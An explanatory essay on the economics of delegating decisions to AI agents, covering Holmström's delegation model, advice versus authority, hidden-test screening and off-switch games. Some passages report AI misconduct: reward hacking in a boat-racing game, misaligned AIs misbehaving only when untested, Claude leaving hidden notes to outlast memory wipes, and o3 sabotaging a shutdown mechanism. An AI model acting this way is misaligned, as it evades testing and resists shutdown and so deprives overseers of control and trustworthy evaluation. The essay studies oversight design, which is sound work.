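# Delegating Decisions to an AI Agent: The Game Theory, and How It Relates to Team Production

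## What it means to delegate a decision

A person or firm delegates a decision by letting someone else make it while still bearing the consequences. For example, a chief executive may leave pricing to a division manager, or a legislature may leave safety rules to an agency. Economists have built formal models of delegation since the 1970s, and the same models are now used for AI systems that choose or act on someone's behalf.

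Suppose a bank is deciding whether to let an AI approve small-business loans without a loan officer's signature. The bank is the principal, since the decision is meant to serve its interests and it chooses whether to delegate. The delegate is whoever the bank lets make the decision, whether the AI or an employee. The bank has a good reason to delegate, because the delegate will have gone through the applicant's accounts and the bank's managers will not. It also has a reason to hesitate, because a loan officer judged on loan volume will lean towards lending, and an AI may do the same if its developer trained it on approvals from a boom year. Alignment, which economists often call congruence, is how closely the delegate's preferences over outcomes match the principal's.

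This matters whenever the AI ranks the options differently from the bank, even if the AI has no desires. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a difference can arise. The AI may be wrong about what is good for its user, or it may also give weight to another objective, such as the interests of the platform that supplies it.

Delegating to an employee raises a second difficulty, because the principal often can't see the employee's effort, meaning work a person would rather avoid, such as gathering information or checking a result. This creates moral hazard, an incentive to put in less effort than agreed. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) lists the delegation of decisions as a common case, along with insurance and labour contracts. Moral hazard also arises in team production, where several people's efforts create one shared output and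 individual contributions are hard to identify.

Delegation is a game because each side's best choice depends on the other's. The bank writes its lending rules knowing that the delegate will use whatever discretion they leave. If the bank asks for a report instead, the delegate has reason to slant it, given how the bank will use it. Theorists solve such a game backwards, first working out what the delegate would do under each possible rule and then looking for the rule whose results the principal likes best. That rule may not maximize welfare, the total payoff of the people in the model.

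### Limiting the choices

Bengt Holmström introduced the delegation problem in 1977 and published it in 1984 as *On The Theory of Delegation*. The principal cannot pay the delegate according to how the choice turns out, and can only fix the set of choices the delegate may make, which is the delegate's discretion. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, give the examples of regulators who can only accept or refuse what a private firm proposes, and investors whose financial advisers have no contractual stake in the investors' returns. Holmström's setup seems to suit an AI even better than it suits people, because a bonus gives an AI no reason to choose differently, and a limit, such as a maximum loan size, can be written into its software.

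*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) restates the standard example, which has one unknown number, the state t. Let t be the loan size that would be best for the bank, on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Only the delegate sees t. If the loan made is d, the bank loses (d − t)², so large errors hurt much more than small ones. The delegate's ideal loan is t + b, where b is the bias, and the delegate's loss grows with the square of the distance from that ideal. A smaller b means closer alignment. Suppose both sides know that b is 0.2.

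If the bank decides by itself, its best choice is to lend 0.5 every time. Its expected loss is then the variance of a number spread evenly over an interval of length 1, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

If the bank delegates fully, the delegate lends t + 0.2 in every state. The loan is always 0.2 too large, so the loss is always 0.2², or 0.040. The bank does better accepting this constant error than guessing. In general, the loss from full delegation is b², which is below the 1/12 loss from guessing as long as b is less than about 0.29.

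Now suppose the bank caps loans at some size c. The cap binds when the delegate would like to lend more than c, which happens in all states above c − b. In those states the loan is c whatever the file contains, so c should be the best single guess for them. Because the states are equally likely, that guess is their midpoint, (c − b + 1)/2. Setting c equal to this gives c = 1 − b. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) states the condition for a wider class of preferences and distributions: the cap should be the decision the principal would favour knowing only that the state is high enough for the cap to bind.

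With b = 0.2 the cap is 0.8 and it binds in states above 0.6. In the 60% of cases below that point the delegate lends t + 0.2 and the bank loses 0.040, as before. In the other 40% the loan is 0.8 and the state lies somewhere between 0.6 and 1, so the average loss is the variance over an interval of length 0.4, which is 0.4²/12, or 0.0133. Together:

0.6 × 0.040 + 0.4 × 0.0133 = 0.029

In this example, the cap never leaves the bank worse off, even though it discards what the delegate knows about the high states. Without the cap, the bank's error is 0.2 in every state. With it, the error falls from 0.2 at t = 0.6 to zero at t = 0.8, then rises, reaching 0.2 again only at t = 1.

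If the delegate is an employee whose loss counts equally in welfare, the cap raises the employee's expected loss by about 0.021 and lowers the bank's by only 0.011, so together they are worse off than under full delegation. If the delegate is an AI, only the bank's loss counts (the example leaves out borrowers), so the same cap can raise welfare.

### Does closer alignment earn more discretion?

For any b up to one half, the bank's expected loss under the best cap is b² − (4/3)b³, and the permitted loans run from b to 1 − b. The lower limit doesn't constrain the delegate, because a delegate with this bias never wants to lend less than b. The width of the range, 1 − 2b, is a simple measure of discretion. It falls from 0.8 when b is 0.1 to 0.2 when b is 0.4. At b = 0.5 the only permitted loan is 0.5, which the bank would have chosen alone, so the bank gains nothing by delegating.

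Political scientists call this pattern the Ally Principle. Delegates get more freedom when their preferences are closer to the delegator's. The pattern holds well beyond the example. Ball and Gao show that the best cap falls as the bias rises, for an informed delegate and fairly general preferences. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) find in *Optimal delegation* that when preferences are sufficiently aligned, the best rule is to permit a single unbroken range of choices.

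People seem to act on the principle too. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, ran a laboratory experiment with three projects. The principal and the delegate preferred the same project in three of the four possible states and had opposed preferences in the fourth. Given the payoffs, a principal who delegates should allow all three projects if the chance of agreement is above 70%, exclude the delegate's favourite in the conflict state if the chance is between about 52% and 70%, and allow only one project if the chance is lower. Participants who delegated tightened their restrictions as interests diverged.

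One limit of the principle is that it assumes the state can be any number. Anesi and Seidmann keep the rest of Holmström's example but allow only a few evenly spaced states. Suppose the right loan is always 0, 0.5 or 1, b is still 0.2, and the bank permits only those three loans. In state 0 the delegate would like 0.2, but picks 0 because it is closer to 0.2 than 0.5 is. The delegate also picks the right loan in the other states, so the bank always gets its ideal loan, because the gaps between the permitted loans are too wide for the delegate's bias to change its choice.

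If the bias rises from 0.25 to 0.3, the best list moves from 0, 0.5 and 1 to roughly 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03. The delegate still has three options, all slightly closer to what the delegate wants, so a small loss of alignment need not reduce discretion. The principal still always prefers a less biased delegate to a more biased one, which is a weaker version of the principle.

When the delegate is an AI, the more worrying assumption may be that its bias is a single known number. Zhang and colleagues had five AI models choose working hours for a hypothetical worker from lists that showed income, fatigue, unmet need and an overall score. When instructed to serve the worker faithfully, the models picked the best-scoring option in every run. Given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly stayed with the best option, while GLM moved mostly towards lower incomes, GPT-mini mostly towards higher ones, and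 Qwen substantially in both directions. An upper limit does not stop a delegate from choosing too low. The conflicts were instructed and the task was artificial, so the results are weak evidence about how large such departures would be in a bank, but they suggest that a principal cannot safely assume it knows which direction the departures will take.

### Delegating or asking for advice

The bank could instead keep the decision and ask the delegate what the right loan is, hoping to get the information without giving up control. This works badly in the standard example. If the bank believed every report, the delegate would report 0.2 more than the truth. If the bank subtracted 0.2 to correct for this, the delegate would add more. The bank therefore can't trust exact reports, only coarse ones.

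With b = 0.2, the delegate can credibly convey only whether the state is below or above 0.1. The bank then lends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.05 for "below" and 0.55 for "above". A delegate who sees a state of exactly 0.1 would like a loan of 0.3, which is equally far from both, so the delegate gains nothing by misreporting a state on either side of the line. The bank's expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or 0.061, which is lower than the loss from guessing but clearly higher than the loss under full delegation.

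In *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), Dessein found that delegating beats asking for advice unless the conflict of interest is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof explain that this is because a given bias distorts the delegate's messages far more than the delegate's decisions. In the example, the bank's loss is b² + 1/48 with two-part advice and b² with full delegation. Finer advice becomes possible when b is below 1/12, but the loss is still more than b². Once b reaches 0.25, advice conveys nothing.

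The principal's expected loss under each arrangement is:

| Bias b | Decide alone | Ask for advice | Delegate fully | Delegate with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

Full delegation becomes a bad idea between the second and third rows. Capped delegation is better than every other option until b reaches one half.

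A bank should treat this result with some caution, because it assumes that loans can vary by degrees. If the bank can only accept or refuse an application, the delegate needs just two messages, and a bank that always follows the recommendation makes the same loans as one that delegates. Advice also improves when the conflict of interest depends on something only the delegate can see, as it did in the experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof. Delegates in that experiment almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it when they did not, and their messages were more informative than the simplest equilibrium predictions allowed. Principals often kept authority and relied on advice, and they did not delegate significantly more as alignment improved.

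As a compromise, a principal can let the delegate choose but keep a veto. Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. Marino (2007) disputes this in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*. In his model, the principal does better with a veto at any feasible level of conflict if the threat of refusal deters the delegate from making low-quality proposals. A bank facing a stream of weak applications is arguably closer to Marino's case.

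### Formal and real authority

In everything above, the delegate knows the state from the start and the principal never learns it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, let both sides work to become informed, and so distinguish formal from real authority. Decision authority, the right to make the final choice, is formal if a rule or contract grants it and real if it comes from knowing more than the formal holder. A credit committee that signs forty files in an afternoon has formal authority over the loans, but the officer who prepared the files has most of the real authority.

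The committee need not be lazy for this to happen. In the model several projects look alike at first, and at least one of them would be a disaster. A principal who has learned nothing does better to rubber-stamp the delegate's proposal than to pick at random. Say that the principal's favourite project is worth B to it and that the delegate's favourite is worth αB, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures alignment. The principal learns all the payoffs with probability p and the delegate with probability q, and each of them can raise that probability at a growing cost. Before those costs, the principal's expected payoff is

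pB + (1 − p)qαB if it keeps formal authority, and

qαB + (1 − q)pB if it hands formal authority over.

The first exceeds the second by pq(1 − α)B. Formal authority matters only when both sides are informed, because only then can the principal overrule a proposal it knows is second-best. The difference is never negative, so if p and q were fixed, the principal would have no reason to give up authority unless the delegate accepted lower pay in return.

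Delegation changes both p and q. A delegate who can be overruled gains from learning mainly when the principal has not learned. If the principal gives up the power to overrule, the delegate benefits from its effort more often, so q rises. The principal then has less use for its own information, so p falls. Aghion and Tirole call the two sides of this trade-off initiative and loss of control.

A small example shows how close the choice between delegating and keeping authority can be. Suppose each side values its own favourite project at 1 and the other side's at α, and the cost of learning is the square of the probability of becoming informed. With α = 0.6, handing over formal authority raises the delegate's probability of being informed from 0.29 to 0.41 and lowers the principal's from 0.41 to 0.29. The principal's payoff after costs falls from 0.346 to 0.334. With α = 0.8, the probabilities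 change less, and the principal's payoff rises from 0.391 to 0.398. Closer alignment makes delegating the better choice in this example, which is the same conclusion as the Ally Principle, reached by a different route.

Checking therefore has a drawback here that it lacks in most models of supervision. When the task is to find out which loan is a good one, a principal who investigates everything gives the delegate less reason to investigate. Closer monitoring does improve behavior when everyone knows in advance what misconduct is, as with embezzlement. Aghion and Tirole argue that an overloaded principal helps protect the delegate's initiative, because a busy superior interferes less. They also describe a halfway arrangement in which the delegate acts without prior approval and the principal can reverse the decision afterwards, but loses something by doing so and therefore steps in only when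 the stakes are high.

When the delegate has to work for information, the principal may no longer prefer a perfectly aligned delegate. Ball and Gao return to Holmström's permitted sets with a delegate who must exert effort to learn the state. The best set may exclude choices close to the one the delegate would make without learning the state, so that staying ignorant becomes unattractive. If the two sides agree on everything, this also excludes the choice the principal would want an uninformed delegate to make. A slight bias separates the two choices, so the exclusion harms the principal less. When the difficulty of learning the state falls within a certain range, the principal prefers a slightly biased delegate to an unbiased one.

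The argument from initiative applies to people, but having the final say gives an AI no new reason to work. It may still change how hard the employees around the AI work. Models of the choice between an employee and an AI start from these two points. One result in Aghion and Tirole applies to both kinds of delegate. If the principal would learn the answer with a probability of at least α, then under delegation it would rather the delegate learned nothing, so it might as well keep the decision. The loans a bank already understands well should therefore be the last it delegates.

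## Delegating to an AI whose aims are uncertain

In the lending example, the bank could work out the best cap because it knew its delegate's bias. A bank that buys an AI from a developer will rarely know the AI's bias, so it has to decide how much to delegate while unsure what the AI will try to achieve.

### Why an AI's aims are hard to specify

Economists usually take an employee's preferences as fixed, but an AI's objective comes from its developer, who could in principle make it match the principal's exactly. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that developers will routinely fall short of this, for much the same reasons that firms don't write complete contracts.

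A complete contract would state what each side owes in every circumstance. Real contracts have gaps because nobody thinks of everything, drafting takes time, and courts cannot verify some of the facts that matter. A reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour in training, has gaps for similar reasons. Its designers overlook cases, stop refining it when more work would take too much time or money, and leave out goals that they don't know how to turn into a score. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The system learned to collect points by circling a cluster of targets and never finished the race.

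Gaps in contracts between people do less harm than gaps in an AI's reward, because law and custom fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays for each box she carries across a room. If a vase is in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she expects that if she broke it she would have to pay for the damage, lose her reputation or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. A rule about vases would not help much, since the right choice depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need at once, the vase hardly matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that a robust solution will need an AI that can consult outside norms, as the worker does.

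Rewarding whatever is easy to measure can make things worse. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for one part of a job draws effort away from the parts nobody can measure, so a school that pays teachers for test scores gets more test preparation and less of everything else. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to a self-driving car. Its designers can easily reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers, so they may have to weaken the reward for speed to get any courtesy. A bank that scores its AI only on defaults should expect it to turn away sound but unusual businesses.

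Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, draw the same conclusion about newer systems, that an AI agent optimizes something but nobody can be sure what. They also cite work that questions whether language models have stable preferences. That doubt is a problem for most of the models that follow, which assume the AI has a fixed objective that the principal does not know.

### Limiting what the AI sees

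Holmström's principal limits the delegate's choices, whereas the principal in *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) limits the delegate's information. For example, a hospital has to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. Its records show what share of patients the treatment would help, but not which ones. The hospital picks some further attributes of the patients, shows them to an AI, and asks how they relate to the need for treatment. It then treats every group in which the AI reports that at least half the patients need treatment. The hospital's payoff rises by 1 for each patient it treats correctly, falls by 1 for each it treats wrongly, and does not change for those it leaves untreated.

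The AI is either aligned and reports the truth, or hostile and gives the most damaging report it can. The hospital cannot tell which. It can only check that the report agrees with the hospital's records, including the overall share of patients who need treatment.

Suppose that share is 40%. If the hospital ignores the AI, it treats nobody, because treating nobody has a payoff of 0 and treating everyone has an average payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

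Now suppose the hospital reveals an attribute that splits the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and that the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment. An aligned AI reports this, and the payoff is 0.4. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report agrees with the records. The hospital treats the larger group, none of whom need treatment, and the payoff is −0.6.

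Let w be the weight that the hospital puts on the best case. Revealing the attribute is then worth

0.4w − 0.6(1 − w) = w − 0.6,

which is better than ignoring the AI only if w is above 0.6. An even chance is not enough, because a hostile AI can get more patients wrongly treated than an aligned AI can get correctly treated.

The hospital can do better than this all-or-nothing choice. The loss of 0.6 is possible because the AI can steer treatment towards the larger group. Suppose the attribute instead picks out a small share s of the patients. To get the other patients treated, the AI would have to report that at least half of them need it, or (1 − s)/2 of all patients. When s is below 20%, that is more than 40% of all patients, so the hospital would know the report is false. The AI can therefore affect only the small group. With s just under 20%, the best payoff is about 0.2 and the worst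 about −0.2.

This hedge is worth 0.2w − 0.2(1 − w), or 0.4w − 0.2. It beats ignoring the AI when w is above one half, but full trust beats the hedge when w is above two-thirds.

| What the hospital reveals | Best case | Worst case | Best choice when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | below 1/2 |
| An attribute of just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/2 and 2/3 |
| An attribute of 40% of patients | 0.4 | −0.6 | above 2/3 |

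The size of the group matters a lot near the limit. If 21% of patients have the attribute, a hostile AI can claim that just over half of the other 79% need treatment. At worst, the hospital treats 60% of its patients wrongly and 19% correctly, for a payoff of −0.41. The extra percentage point roughly doubles the possible damage but adds only 0.01 to the possible gain.

A treatment is easier to protect when fewer patients need it. If fewer than a third need it, then even when an attribute picks out all of them, the remaining patients are too large a group for the AI to misrepresent. Each additional patient an aligned AI could help is then also one a hostile AI could harm, so the hospital should trust the AI whenever w is above one half. A hospital that will accept the mistreatment of at most 10% of its patients can reveal several rare attributes, as long as the groups they pick out add up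 to no more than 10% of patients.

A hospital usually knows how often patients need treatment in different groups, not just overall. Fudenberg and Liang describe two groups of patients, one in which 65% need treatment and one in which 52% do. As the hospital grows more suspicious of the AI, it should restrict it in the 65% group first, because it can still safely let the AI influence about 30% of those patients. In the 52% group that share is only 4%, so restricting the AI there gives up nearly all the help an aligned AI could offer.

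In an extension, the hospital also chooses attributes that can prove a need for treatment but never rule it out. Even the patients a hostile AI selects then have some chance of benefiting. If 30% of patients need treatment, the hospital should now use the AI as long as the weight on the worst case is below about 71%, compared with 50% before. But the gains at these higher weights are tiny, about 0.007 per patient at a weight of 60%.

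The value of w should reflect how useful the attributes are as well as how likely the AI is to be aligned, because the best case also assumes that the attribute predicts need perfectly. If the attribute is useless, an aligned AI adds nothing, while a hostile one can still get the 60% group treated, for a payoff of −0.12. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for later work. An AI that leans towards treating too many people would do less damage than their hostile one, so these thresholds are probably too cautious for ordinary commercial bias.

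People may also set w too high. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports laboratory evidence that people expect AI to choose as humans would, and as they themselves would. Suppose an AI makes the choice that suits the average person, and a user's own ideal differs from that by θ. If her loss is the square of the error, she loses θ² by delegating. She should delegate only if the effort of working out the answer herself would be a greater loss. If she wrongly believes that the AI allows for half of her difference, she expects to lose only θ²/4, and so delegates some decisions she should have made herself. People with unusual tastes can lose the most from this mistake because their θ is larger.

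### Values, beliefs and reach

Many people use a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay, because the adviser knows more than they do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of ordinary, moderate misalignment. It separates the delegate's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach (the options open to it). The principal may be uncertain about each of them.

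In one of the paper's examples, the delegate knows more than the principal but has different values. A box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and the principal can open it or leave it. Opening it is worth 2 on average, so she would open it if she decided alone. The delegate learns one amount that the box doesn't contain, but it values opening the box at either 4 more or 3 less than she does, with equal probability. If their values matched, delegating would raise her average payoff to 2.33. With the mismatch, her average payoff from delegating is 1.92, slightly less than from deciding alone, so she should keep the decision.

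Whether a person should delegate to an AI depends heavily on how many kinds of decision she is handing over. Suppose she wants to delegate every decision that might come up. If she and the AI share the same values, she must trust its beliefs completely, meaning that if she learns it expects at least a certain amount from an option, she must come to expect at least that much too. If their values may differ, the condition is stricter. Once she learned what the AI believes and values, she would have to agree with its ranking of every pair of options. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that delegating everything requires nearly perfect alignment.

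Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Suppose the principal will have the chance to buy a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. She thinks rain is 50% likely. The AI will forecast either 60% or 40%, and she believes it is far too timid, so that rain is certain when the forecast is 60% and impossible when it is 40%. Whatever the price, she is never worse off letting the AI decide than deciding alone. She would still sometimes disagree with its decision. If the price were 0.9 and the forecast 60%, she would want to buy and the AI would refuse, but without the AI she would have refused too.

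Delegating can be worthwhile even when the delegate has no better information, if it can reach more options. In another example, the principal faces one of three boxes at random. She opens those with a non-negative average value and earns 0.67 on average. The delegate has the same beliefs and values but can also reach two better boxes, and it averages 1.9 across all five. The principal would gain from delegating as long as the delegate kept less than 1.23 for itself. Greater reach can also be a reason not to delegate to an AI, because a system with access to every account in a bank has more ways than a loan officer to cause a large loss, as well as more ways to help.

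All this assumes that the principal can put probabilities on an AI's values, beliefs and reach, but the framework doesn't supply those probabilities. Herrmann and colleagues suggest learning them by delegating repeatedly and watching the results, though they recommend this mainly when mistakes do little harm. When mistakes can do serious harm, the principal would rather learn from tests.

### Testing an AI that cannot recognize a test

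If an AI knows when it is being tested, it can behave well until it passes and then do as it likes, so the principal learns nothing from the test. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) propose that the principal run the AI through simulations of the task and erase its memory after each one, which would be hard to do with an employee. The AI knows that it will be tested, but never knows whether its current task is a test.

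If a misaligned AI always misbehaves, it fails the tests and the principal never deploys it. Always behaving well would get it deployed, but it would then gain nothing it wants. Its best plan is to misbehave some of the time, and because it can't tell tests from real use, it must do so at the same rate in both. This helps the principal because the tests catch some misaligned AIs, which Chen and colleagues call screening, and those that pass behave well part of the time after deployment, which they call disciplining.

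A principal who commits in advance to the number of tests and the pass mark can get very close to the best available result, given enough tests. When a misaligned AI would do more harm than good even on its best behaviour, the principal deploys only AIs that pass every test, and almost no misaligned AI passes them all. In other cases, a misaligned AI values deployment so much that it will behave well most of the time to get it, and the principal can benefit from deploying it. A principal who cannot commit still benefits from screening, but does no better than it would by deploying only aligned AIs.

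The value of testing depends heavily on whether the AI remembers earlier tests. If it does, the principal can still keep it uncertain about whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. But this plan sometimes requires deploying the AI at a point where a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. A principal who fears misalignment would refuse to deploy it then, and Chen and colleagues prove that such tests are worthless without commitment.

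*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) works through a similar case with 1,000 tests, in which the AI's best plan depends heavily on what it wants. Suppose an AI is indifferent between behaving well after deployment and not being deployed. Its best plan is to misbehave about once in 1,001 tasks, and the tests catch it about 63% of the time. An AI that hates behaving well as much as it enjoys misbehaving would misbehave about half the time, and the tests would almost certainly catch it. The AIs most likely to pass are therefore those that will do the least harm per task, which is reassuring unless a single bad act could be catastrophic.

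The results hold only if the tests look like the real task, the AI carries no memory from one test to the next, and the principal can judge whether the AI behaved well. Chen and colleagues note that the last condition is plausible for something like a mathematical proof but doubtful for long projects, which are also hard to simulate.

They relax the first condition. Screening still works if the AI picks up clues about whether it is being tested, as long as every clue that can appear in real use also keeps appearing in tests. A single detail that never appears in a test would break the scheme, and *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes the same point about AIs that can tell a simulation from the real world. The memory condition may not hold either. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, expecting its memory to be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes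 for later copies of itself.

### When an AI will hand a decision back

A principal who has delegated too much may want to take a decision back. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI would let that happen. The AI's only aim is to maximize the human's payoff, but it isn't sure what that payoff is. It can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either approve it or switch the AI off.

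Suppose the AI thinks that an action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off yields 0. If the human knows what the action is worth and never makes a mistake, waiting for the human's decision yields 0.6, because the human allows the action only if it is good. The human's answer is useful information, so the AI defers without being told to.

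Now let the human give the wrong answer with probability q. Waiting then yields

0.6(1 − q) − 0.4q = 0.6 − q.

For this to be better than acting, q must be below 0.4. If the human is less reliable than that, the AI helps her more by ignoring her.

The threshold depends on the AI's confidence. If the AI believes that the action is good with probability r, above one half, and the human errs with probability q, then acting yields 2r − 1 and waiting yields r − q. The AI defers only if q is less than 1 − r. An AI that is 99% sure will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time, and one that is completely sure never gains by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that overriding the human is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is that an AI that is equally confident but wrong would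 also override the human.

Developers might try to avoid this by making the AI less confident. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this strengthens the AI's incentive to defer, but that the AI is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Extra doubt makes it less useful, and the loss is larger when the AI has more actions to choose from.

A fixed error rate is a simplification, because in the original model people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This favours deferring to them on the decisions that matter most. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of human error and any beliefs the AI might hold, and finds that the AI's choice depends on five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also allow for imperfect human reasoning. They confirm that an AI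 will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's payoff, although, as the example shows, uncertainty alone does not guarantee this.

Other replies question the original game's assumptions about asking. The game leaves out the time and attention that each question takes from the human. If these reduce the payoff by k, waiting yields 0.6 − q − k, and a busy supervisor affects the AI's choice much as an unreliable one does. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might doubt that the human's answer would reveal her actual preferences.

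The most damaging reply may be that of Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, because it keeps the human perfectly rational and still finds that the AI should sometimes act without asking. In their example a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is the old or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

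| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff from running the code is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2, so the overall average is 1. The pair does better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises the average to 7/4. If the AI could tell her whether the code was old or modern, she could decide every case correctly, and the average would be 2.

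Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer if the human knows everything it knows. When the human knows only some of it, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less often. At a bank, for example, a loan officer and an AI will each know things about an applicant that the other does not. If the bank wants its AI to ask the officer first, it would do well to have the AI pass on everything it has found, because a partial summary might not be enough.

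*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets a stricter standard. It describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise works effectively. An AI that overrides an error-prone human fails this standard, even if the human would have been wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, and at each step the AI chooses whether to act or ask. The AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it does not depend on its uncertainty about the human's payoff.

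Existing systems do not reliably behave like the AI in the original game. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. This result is consistent with the game, which describes what an AI would do if its developers could make it pursue a human's payoff while it was unsure what that payoff was. The experiment suggests that OpenAI had not managed to do this with o3.

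A principal might still learn something about an AI's aims from when it asks for help. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a human correction is worse for a badly aligned AI than for a well-aligned one, because it moves the outcome further from what the AI would have chosen. Willingness to ask could therefore be a sign of alignment. The bank would have to look at which decisions the AI brings to it, not just how many, since a misaligned AI could ask about the loans on which it already agrees with the bank and settle the others alone.

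## Giving the final say to an employee or to an AI

Suppose the bank has solved these problems, and its AI recommends what is best for the bank whenever it can work out what that is. Sometimes it can't, so the bank also has an employee looking for the answer. The bank must decide whose choice counts when the two disagree, and that decision affects how hard the employee looks.

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, study this choice with Aghion and Tirole's model of authority, but have an AI do the principal's share of the investigating at no cost. In one of their examples, the driver of a self-driving lorry may want to speed or to go through a friend's town for lunch, which the AI would not do, but the driver copes better with unusual roadworks. In another, software filters job applicants for a hiring manager, who may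 discriminate but can notice things that are not on a CV.

### The model

As in Aghion and Tirole's version, the bank chooses among projects that look alike at first, one of which would be a disaster. The employee's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the bank, while the bank's favourite is worth B to the bank and βb to her. As before, α measures alignment from the bank's side; β measures it from hers, and both are above 0 and at most 1. Doing nothing is worth 0 to each side, which is better than choosing blindly.

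The bank first gives the final say to the employee or the AI. The employee then chooses her effort e, which is the probability that she learns what every project is worth. Effort lowers her payoff by g(e), and each extra unit lowers it by more than the last. The AI learns the same thing with probability E, its reliability, which everyone knows in advance. The side without the final say then reports to the other, and can leave things out but cannot lie. Finally, the side with the final say picks a project.

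An employee with the final say picks her own favourite if she has learned the payoffs. If only the AI has learned them, she accepts its recommendation, because the bank's favourite is still worth more to her than nothing. The expected payoffs are

bank: eαB + (1 − e)EB

employee: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e).

An AI with the final say picks the bank's favourite if it has learned the payoffs, so what the employee knows matters only when the AI has failed:

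bank: EB + (1 − E)eαB

employee: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e).

### Why the employee works less

The employee keeps adding effort until one more unit would cost her as much as it gains her. With the final say, learning the payoffs earns her b instead of the Eβb she could expect from the AI, so she chooses e to satisfy

g′(e) = (1 − Eβ)b,

where g′(e) is the cost of one more unit of effort. If the AI has the final say, learning earns her b only when the AI has failed, so

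g′(e) = (1 − E)b.

The employee's reward for effort is smaller under AI authority unless β is 1, in which case she likes the AI's choice as much as her own. Each unit of AI reliability reduces this reward by b if the AI decides, but by only βb if she does. An employee with the final say therefore puts in less effort as the AI improves, and her effort falls more if she likes the AI's choices more.

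Athey and colleagues describe this as falling asleep at the wheel. The employee works less because her work is less likely to change the outcome, not because she is careless. She would do so even if she never misjudged the AI.

### When the AI should decide

Write e_H for her effort when she decides and e_A for her effort when the AI does. The bank prefers AI authority if

(1 − E)αe_A ≥ (α − E)e_H.

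When E is at least α, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so the AI should decide no matter how little the employee then works. A chance E of getting the bank's favourite is worth at least as much to the bank as getting the employee's favourite for certain. When E is below α, the answer depends on how much of the employee's effort the bank would lose by letting the AI decide.

Suppose that the cost of effort is e²/2. Her effort is then (1 − Eβ)b or (1 − E)b, and the AI should decide when

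(1 − E)² ≥ (1 − Eβ)(1 − E/α).

The condition above follows from the effort conditions in the 2020 working paper. The paper itself gives a simpler condition for this case, 1 ≥ αβ, because it inverts the ratio of the two efforts. That simpler condition always holds, which would mean that the AI should always decide.

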